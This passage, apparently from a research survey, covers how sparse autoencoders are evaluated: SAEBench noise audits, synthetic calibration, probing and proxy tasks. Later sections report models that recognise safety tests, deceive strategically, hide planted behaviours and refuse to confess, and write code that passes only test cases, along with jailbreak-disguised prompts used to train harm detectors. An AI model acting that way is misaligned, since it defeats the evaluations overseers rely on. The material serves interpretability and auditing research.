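Aⱼ is the accuracy of probe j before the ablation and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after the latents for class i are gone. If removing the dentist latents costs the dentist probe 20 percentage points and the others 2 points on average, the dentists contribute 0.18. (The SAEBench paper prints the subtractions in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative.)

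Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use labels, and sparse probing scores each prediction directly against them. SCR and TPP also depend on probes trained on the same network's activations, both to choose the latents and to measure the effect of removing them. None of the three metrics measures the network's own output, so they aren't evidence that the network uses the features.

Karvonen and colleagues tried values of N from 5 to 500 and based their main results on 20, few enough latents for a person to inspect. They found similar differences between designs for N from 5 to 50, but not at 500.

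### Scoring one autoencoder five times

New autoencoder designs often score only slightly differently from existing ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares two new designs with older ones on sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and describes the sparse probing differences as marginal. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of whether SAEBench can support such comparisons. It covers those three metrics, automated interpretability, RAVEL and a larger version of sparse probing. The larger version, based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes the classifier's settings on held-out data.

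Chanin first scored a published Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the scores therefore came from the benchmark. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs to estimate s, two autoencoders' scores must differ by about

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.9s

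before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
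| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 or 20 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself. At 20, the setting SAEBench emphasises, the average score is 0.045 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.06. SCR is much steadier at 20, with an average of 0.263 and a smallest reliable difference of about 0.03.

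For single-latent probing on the original datasets, the smallest reliable difference between single runs is 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.029 between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder, which is too small to establish with one run of each. They used three training runs, and averaging three scores lowers the smallest reliable difference to about 0.02.

SAEBench averages the automated interpretability score over 1,000 latents, so the score varies less here than in van der Ben and colleagues' tests of individual latents.

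Retraining the autoencoder adds more variation. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of Matryoshka three times each and divided the variance in each score between versions, training runs and checkpoints. For SCR with 10 latents removed, the version accounted for 9% of the variance and the training run for 45%. A different version scored highest in each of the three sets of runs. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions reliably: four basic statistics such as explained variance, sparse probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five, and RAVEL. However, the four versions may have been about equally good, in which case even an ideal metric could not have separated them.

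### Scores that fall as training continues

To compare more varied autoencoders, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Explained variance, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved during training. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing also distinguished the four autoencoders clearly, with differences between them five to seven times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints, compared with about three to four times for the original version.

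SCR and TPP fell during training for all four autoencoders when Chanin removed 50 or more latents. With 10 removed, TPP rose slightly for all four, while SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders. For one of them, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured, which is three times the smallest reliable difference.

The measured trends leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they show only that scores fell after that point. They don't establish Chanin's conclusion that these metrics imply an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

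The starting point also explains an apparent conflict with earlier results. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced SCR and TPP and tested whether both rose during training. Both did on average, but training lasted only about 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. SCR may rise quickly and then decline slowly, in which case the early experiment covered mainly the rise.

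TPP had already produced an odd result in the SAEBench paper, where autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B scored higher than those trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading much into this, since TPP measures changes in probe accuracy and the probes on the random network started from lower accuracy.

A falling score shows that a metric is flawed only if the features are improving. Training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, which can favour absorption and merged features. Latents could therefore become worse at separating gender from profession while explained variance rises, and a falling SCR score would then be correct. The continued rise in RAVEL and sparse probing scores makes this less likely, but those metrics measure different things from SCR. We would need to know how good the features really are to tell whether SCR is flawed.

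### Calibrating the scores against planted features

On artificial data, the quality of the features is known. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity each, on SynthSAEBench, a dataset with 16,384 planted features. Chanin then built artificial versions of the three label-based metrics, replacing human labels with the record of which features fired. For example, a sparse probing question became "is feature 1,347 firing?"

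A good metric should put the autoencoders in the same order as their true quality. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of autoencoders and dᵢ is the difference between autoencoder i's two ranks. If the true order of four autoencoders is 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric swaps the first two, the sum of squared differences is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

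Chanin measured quality by MCC, which compares decoder directions with the planted ones, and by F1, which compares when latents and features fire. A metric passed if it tracked either one.

The audit also includes negative controls, which are tasks that test features the autoencoders probably don't track. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, and Chanin assumed that these would cover roughly the 4,096 most common features. The control tasks use the other 12,288. There is no obvious reason why tracking the common features more accurately would improve results on the untracked ones, so the correlation between autoencoder quality and scores on these tasks should be near zero.

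The table gives rank correlations with MCC. "Few", "more" and "most" mean 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 removed latents for TPP and SCR.

| Task | Few | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, covered features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, mixtures of covered and uncovered features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, uncovered features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
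| TPP, covered features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, uncovered features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, covered features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, with moderate to high correlations where they are expected and low correlations on the control. The mixtures imitate human concepts that combine several of a network's features, such as "the letter L", which covers both capital and lower-case forms.

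One weakness is that the metric saturates. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder answered the single-feature questions with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the metric could barely distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. Saturation may matter less on language models, where scores with up to five latents are well below 1, but nobody knows what score perfect features would achieve there.

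TPP does not correlate with MCC when 10 latents are removed. The correlation is higher when more latents are removed, but it is higher still on features the autoencoders were not supposed to cover. TPP correlates negatively with F1 on covered features at all three settings.

For SCR, the answer depends on N, the number of latents removed. At N = 500, better autoencoders tend to score worse (correlation −0.64). Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that the patterns at 500 differ from those at smaller settings, so this result mostly supports their warning. The correlation of −0.31 at N = 50 is a more serious problem for SCR, because 50 is within the range where they found consistent results. At N = 10 the correlation is 0.65, about as good as that of sparse probing, and in Chanin's sweep it stays positive up to N = 20.

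However, SCR at 10 fails another test. Chanin built an oracle, an autoencoder whose decoder holds the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and whose encoder returns exactly how strongly each one fires. No autoencoder of that size could represent those features better, yet 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders had a higher SCR score.

One possible reason is that N is fixed in advance. The unwanted attribute in these tasks is either a single planted feature or a combination of two, so the oracle represents it with one or two latents. Removing ten latents then deletes at least eight features unrelated to the attribute, and the probe may rely on some of them. An autoencoder that spreads the attribute over ten latents would lose fewer unrelated features. This would also explain why better autoencoders do worse at N = 500. Chanin does not test this explanation. If it is correct, SCR's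 performance on a language model depends on how many latents a concept such as gender occupies, which may be many more than two.

### What the successful metrics cannot detect

Chanin also damaged a real Gemma-2-2B autoencoder in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each latent had another latent's direction. The other had random weights, with the firing threshold adjusted so that about as many latents were active as before. Chanin scored the original and both damaged versions on a reduced set of tasks, so the figures differ from those in the noise table.

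| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability did not detect the shuffled decoder, because they depend only on when latents fire. SCR, which Chanin advises against, fell to zero. TPP fell too, but it was too noisy in these runs for the drop to be reliable.

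Sparse probing's correlation with MCC is indirect, because MCC measures decoder directions, which sparse probing doesn't use. The two presumably correlate in the artificial tests because an autoencoder that learns good directions usually learns a suitable encoder as well. The correlation could disappear for a new design that improves one without the other. Sparse probing has more in common with F1, since both concern firing, but their correlation is −0.22 with 16 latents on covered features. Chanin attributes this to the probe's ability to set its own threshold for each latent, which lets it ignore weak extra firings that count as errors in F1.

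For automated interpretability, SAEBench tests each description on 14 texts, 10 chosen at random and 4 chosen because they activate the latent. A scorer that always predicted no activation would be right about 71% of the time. The score of 0.694 for random weights is no better than that, and the original autoencoder's 0.790 is only modestly better.

### Does the calibration carry over to language models?

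The calibration assumes that a metric which ranks autoencoders correctly on planted features will also rank them correctly on a language model. Applying proofs of feature recovery to real activations involves a similar step. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), either the activations must satisfy the proof's assumptions, or a further result must show that violating them does little harm.

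Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap and depend on each other, so nobody knows how to set these values realistically. Matryoshka's success on both planted features and SAEBench offers little reassurance, because its SAEBench success comes partly from high scores on SCR and TPP, metrics that the audit rejects.

Chanin partly tested this assumption by repeating the calibration on three variants of the artificial data. For each variant, Chanin trained five new autoencoders and also scored three damaged ones and an oracle. The table gives rank correlations with MCC, first for the trained autoencoders alone and then with the damaged ones and the oracle added.

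| Artificial data | Sparse probing, 16 latents | SCR, 10 latents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Features fire half as often | 0.00 / 0.68 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 1.00 / 1.00 | −0.10 / 0.13 |
| Firing strengths vary more | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.64 |

Chanin treats the range of SCR's correlations, from 0.90 to −0.10, as a sign that SCR is unreliable. But among the trained autoencoders, sparse probing's correlations range just as widely, from 1.00 to 0.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relationship between sparsity and MCC in that variant, but does not consider a similar explanation for SCR. Both ranges could be due to chance. With only five autoencoders, a metric whose true correlation is 0.65 would have a measured correlation of −0.10 or less roughly one time in ten.

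The correlations for all nine autoencoders are clearer evidence in favour of sparse probing, since they stay between 0.68 and 1.00 in the variants. But they mostly show that sparse probing separates badly damaged autoencoders from working ones, which is easier than ranking the working ones.

The negative-control results also changed. In the two variants where features fire more often or vary more in strength, sparse probing's correlation on uncovered features rose to about 0.7, so it no longer passed the control. TPP's correlation on covered features, across all nine autoencoders, rose from 0.18 on the original data to between 0.65 and 0.77. But among the five trained autoencoders, its correlation on uncovered features was between 0.60 and 1.00. The assessment of each metric therefore depends partly on details of the artificial data that nobody can check against a real network.

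Some of the audit's findings do not depend on artificial data. TPP is too noisy at small N for comparing single runs, whatever features Gemma-2-2B has. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing is the steadiest of the label-based metrics on real autoencoders. The calibration did not cover its advantage over the original version, because the artificial tasks use neither set of datasets.

Two of the metrics that Chanin recommends reporting, automated interpretability and RAVEL, have not been calibrated. SynthSAEBench can't be used to calibrate them because it provides only lists of numbers, while automated interpretability needs text for a language model to describe and RAVEL needs a network whose answers can change. Both metrics have little noise and improve with training, but a metric that measured something other than feature quality could do the same. RAVEL also has the advantage of detecting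 the shuffled decoder.

The case against SCR is weakest at 10 or 20 latents, where its scores are fairly steady and correlate positively with true quality on the original artificial data. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also gives some support for SCR on language models. Across 246 autoencoders, it reports a rank correlation of 0.46 between SCR and a combination of two criteria, which are roughly whether latents fully capture a signal and whether removing them leaves other signals intact. These criteria are computed from the autoencoders, so the result does not show that SCR tracks true features. Researchers have continued to use SCR to measure quality. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), published three months after the audit, says that a higher SCR score means a better autoencoder.

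Without SCR and TPP, the evidence for Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric because it measures one specific fault, not overall quality. Karvonen and colleagues found that all the designs scored within a narrow range on sparse probing.

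## Can success at a task with a known answer stand in for true features?

Nobody can check whether results on planted features carry over to a real network. Some researchers therefore propose setting aside whether features are true and judging a method by whether it helps with a task whose answer anyone can check, and whether it beats the best simple alternative. This relies on the prediction that someone who has found a network's real concepts should be able to do something useful with them. But a method might find true features that give no advantage because a simpler method already does the job, or it might help even though its features are wrong.

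### Probes built from latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the prediction on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. They compared ordinary probes, trained on the activations, with probes trained on 16 or 128 latents, selected by the rule SAEBench uses for sparse probing.

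Even perfect latents might not help much when good labels are plentiful, because a linear probe can learn the same weights that the encoder uses to compute a latent. Latents should be more useful when labels are scarce or misleading, because they narrow the choice to a few candidate concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder by using fewer training texts, unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts.

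For the first two, they asked whether a researcher would gain from having latents as an extra option. On each task, they picked the probe with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods available and once with latent-based probes added. The extra option can lower the test score. For example, if an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both sets and a latent-based probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on the test, the researcher picks the latent-based probe and ends up with a test score 0.02 lower.

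With up to 1,024 training texts and no added difficulty, this procedure chose latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training texts, or when one answer made up only 5% of the examples. To test the effect of wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation labels were wrong too. Latents did not help either, with up to half the labels flipped.

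They altered the texts in eight tasks, and ordinary logistic regression generally performed better on the altered texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its automated description was "mentions of living rooms". The latent may detect the English phrase well, in which case the description was too broad and the latent was the wrong choice for the task.

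The choice of baseline also changed the result. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for latents when they combined the latents' activity across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which latents won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also use the whole text, the latents' share fell to 8.7%.

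These results are good evidence that the tested autoencoders add little to existing probing methods, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true representations might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probes, and suggest testing this on networks trained on board games, whose features are better known. In the chess and Othello experiments described earlier, linear probes already scored 0.98 or more, so even perfect latents could hardly have done better.

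### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a safety-relevant task, detecting when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They expected a probe on a few latents to work better on new kinds of prompt than a probe on the whole activation, which can more easily learn incidental patterns.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are phrases or role-play scenarios meant to stop a model from refusing. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks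 and disguises.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompt. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations rather than on a few latents. The AUROC of these probes was lower than that of probes on the original activations by less than 0.001 on the training prompts, but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt. Testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed this loss.

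The latents also helped the team find flaws in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before comparing the probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's better result. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset, where text written by ChatGPT was more likely to end in a full stop, but they could also find it without an autoencoder, by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary probe was most active.

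Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons for the poor results. The autoencoder may have missed relevant concepts or learned distorted versions of them. It may also have represented misleading patterns as cleanly as the relevant concepts, so that training a probe would not favor the right latents. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the network, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. Any of these is a reason not to use the autoencoder for this task, but the last would not be evidence against its latents being true features. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether a network has a single set of true concepts.

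### Proxy tasks and their critics

The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because other groups had found similar results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers drew on this experience to argue that the field should measure progress with proxy tasks, which have objective results today and track a larger goal. Examples are working out the hidden goal of a specially trained model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They also recommended trying simple methods first, such as prompting and probes, and developing complex ones only if those fail.

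In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to make autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately. It learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. The results suggested that autoencoders are good at producing hypotheses about something unexpected in a network, but that simple methods do better when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change.

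Nanda's main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Researchers computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this direction seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, which made them useful again. The method did not need an autoencoder, and nobody had to show that the direction was one of the network's own units. But the direction might also have carried other concepts, some of which could have caused bad behaviour directly. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely in this case but recommends checking for it.

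A proxy task can also diverge from its goal without anyone noticing. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to change the task when they do. One critic objects that the team doesn't specify who should check, when, or how they would recognise the problem.

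This objection is more serious when the goal is to find true features than when it is to catch harmful requests. New kinds of request can reveal that a benchmark for catching harmful ones has become misleading. Recognising that a proxy has drifted from the true features would take independent evidence about those features, and researchers used the proxy because they lacked that evidence.

Critics also argue that researchers can succeed at a task without understanding the network. If they keep only the methods that beat simple baselines, they may abandon work that explains how a network works but doesn't yet improve a score. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that a fix nobody understands may fail without warning on future models, and that knowing why a fix works helps to predict when it will stop working.

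The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by checking a prediction about what an intervention will do. The team also argues that partial understanding is enough for many safety purposes, and accepts that complete reverse-engineering would then no longer be its main aim.

Gao proposes stricter tests instead. One replaces a network's activations with values simulated from written explanations of its features, then checks whether the network still performs as well. This would test the explanations and the network's use of the features together, against the network's own behaviour. But according to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest such tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones for now.

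### Models with a planted trait

One type of proxy task comes closer to testing understanding. Researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, then ask people or an AI agent to identify it from the model's activations. Because the researchers planted the trait, they can check the answer. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation. They trained half the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.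 A language model judged whether any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but on one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The latents pointed the agent towards regulation and criticism of government, and it then asked the right questions. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model when it used other tools.

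A low score may reflect the agent's limits as well as the tool's. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The autoencoder showed latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better agent might have succeeded with the same latents.

The answer key also leaves the features unspecified, because it describes what the model does but not which directions in its activations are responsible. *Pando* (2026) partly addresses this by training models to make decisions with a known rule. For example, a model might read a car description with ten labelled fields and use only some of them to decide whether to buy the car. Researchers can then check whether a tool gives most weight to the fields the rule uses. This provides ground truth about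 which inputs matter, but the directions that represent them inside the network are still unknown.

### How the training gives the trait away

Planting a trait can make it unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 such models with the originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

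δ = average of (h_trained − h_original)

The texts had nothing to do with the planted trait, but δ often revealed it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words obtained from δ included "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data mostly removed the effect.

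In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the training method. They planted three harmless traits in two small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each trait, producing 61 models, including some repeats.

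A trait that shows up more often may be easier to find, so they adjusted the training until models with the same trait displayed it about equally often. They tried to recover the traits with four tools: steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), the logit lens (which converts a middle-layer activation into words the network might predict) and a variant of the logit lens.

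The differences between training methods were large, and the ranking of the methods changed with the trait, the tool and the base model. The most consistent pattern was that traits were often harder to find when the researchers built them into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding them afterwards. Retraining on one trait with the data in a different order made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the results.

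Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the responses of other models, mostly the ones with planted traits. Activation oracles identified the trait 41.1% of the time in directly trained models but 16.3% of the time in their students, even though the students displayed the trait about as often. This is possibly because the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model, while the students were trained only on their teachers' ordinary responses.

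Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the trait substantially harder to find in two cases and easier in two, and had little effect in the other four.

Training can also hide a trait by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that displayed the false baking beliefs equally often, about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, and the other repeated itself. The logit lens showed words related to the trait more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens's success correlated with scores on a test of general knowledge (0.76). The sample is small, and the training method could affect both general knowledge and the trait's visibility without one causing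 the other.

*Pando* argues that failures on planted rules are especially informative, because a method that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. Results from Wang and colleagues weaken this argument. They found that the published models had lost some of their general ability, with conversation scores at about 86% of the original model's. When they retrained 80 of these models with a different method and the same rules, the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its earlier failures may therefore have been due to damage that a naturally trained model would not have.

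### Ranking methods with planted traits

Suppose method A finds 60% of the traits planted by training on documents and 10% of those planted by training on conversations, while method B finds 40% and 30%. A benchmark that used only documents would put A ahead by 20 percentage points, and one that used only conversations would put B ahead by the same amount. With equal numbers of each, both methods would score 35%. Nobody knows which kind of training more closely resembles the way traits arise naturally, and a researcher would need to know that to choose between the methods.

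*The Model Organism Lottery* scores its four tools in different units, so it can't rank them directly. AuditBench uses the same success rate throughout, and its comparison of tools changed with the training method. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models given the stronger training against confession.

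Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models trained in several ways, including student models, and matching the models on how often they display the trait. Wang and colleagues would also check that each model keeps its general abilities and natural style. A tool that did well under all these conditions would be a good choice for finding hidden traits. They found little usable signal from sparse autoencoders and left them out of the main comparison, so the study provides little evidence about which autoencoder designs are better.

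Even a reliable ranking would measure success at finding traits, which doesn't require finding features. For example, the difference δ was enough to identify the subject of the baking model's training, but it is a single average over thousands of texts and doesn't separate the network's activity into units.

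## Can several imperfect measures vouch for one another?

Psychologists often measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They cannot compare a test score with the true amount of anxiety, just as interpretability researchers cannot compare a latent with the true features of a language model. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how to validate a test without that comparison. They called the unobserved property a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures it.

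*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes an account in which a theory of the construct predicts how its measures should relate to other measures, and a test gains support when those predictions come true. For a baseball latent, the theory would predict both which new texts activate it and how ablating it changes the network's output.

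Freiesleben contrasts this with the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter account, which requires the property to exist and to cause the scores. The claim that a latent is one of the network's own units needs something like Borsboom's account, because a latent could meet all the predictions about baseball without being such a unit.

### Telling the feature from the method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether measures agree because they capture the same trait or because they share a method. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate all the scores. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly across methods, which is convergent evidence. Scores for different traits should correlate less, even when they come from the same method, which is discriminant evidence.

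Suppose a researcher uses two methods to score 1,000 texts for baseball and for finance. One method is the average activity of a latent, and the other is a language model's rating of the text. The table gives two invented sets of correlations between the scores.

| Pair of scores | Scores track the feature | Scores track the method |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball latent and baseball rating | 0.70 | 0.15 |
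| Finance latent and finance rating | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Baseball latent and finance latent | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Baseball rating and finance rating | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Baseball latent and finance rating | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Finance latent and baseball rating | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the right-hand column, the two latents correlate with each other far more strongly than either does with the rating for its own topic. Perhaps both latents fire more on long texts, while the language model gives higher ratings to anything clearly written. With 1,000 texts, a correlation of 0.15 is statistically significant, so a researcher who computed only the top row might report it as support for the baseball latent.

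The table is informative only if the two features can vary separately. Scores for "baseball" and "sport", for example, should correlate because the topics do. The table also doesn't reveal mistakes about a single feature that both methods make. If the latent and the language model both score cricket reports as baseball, the shared error raises the correlation in the top row and hardly affects the others, so the results look like the middle column. Agreement is therefore good evidence only when the methods are likely to make different mistakes.

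*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses Campbell and Fiske's table to check measures of how readable and how faithful explanations of a network are. In a less formal example, Jørgensen and Hansen's user tags predicted both when some latents fired and what steering with them did, and a user forgetting a tag doesn't affect what steering does.

Campbell and Fiske distinguished this kind of evidence from reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods. Two training runs of the same autoencoder are about as similar as two methods can be, so agreement between them is evidence of reliability.

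### How often two runs find the same latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Comparing encoder directions as well as decoder directions helps with the problem Bal found, where a latent has the right decoder direction but does not fire when it should.

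Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Both shares are far above chance, because two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would have had no match (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents therefore reappear in most runs, while many others almost never do.

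The unmatched latents tended to have less accurate descriptions, but some had good ones. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and responded to something else. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

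### Consistency as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agreement between runs should be a standard requirement. If latents change with the seed, other researchers cannot replicate findings about them, and somebody has to describe the new latents after every run. These arguments hold whether or not the latents are the network's own units.

Song and colleagues also measure agreement with the MCC (the average absolute cosine over one-to-one pairs), but between two learned sets of directions instead of a learned set and a planted one. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached an MCC of 0.80 on Pythia-160M. The share of latents that match could still be much lower. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a cut-off of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used smaller autoencoders on a different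 part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. The average cosine ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

Song and colleagues also make the stronger claim that agreement between runs can stand in for agreement with the true features. They tested this by planting features in artificial data and training TopK autoencoders from several seeds.

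| Planted features | Latents | MCC with planted features | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The runs never matched one another more closely than they matched the planted features, so Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery. But the planted features fired at random, so the tests left out features that regularly fire together, a common reason autoencoders learn merged directions.

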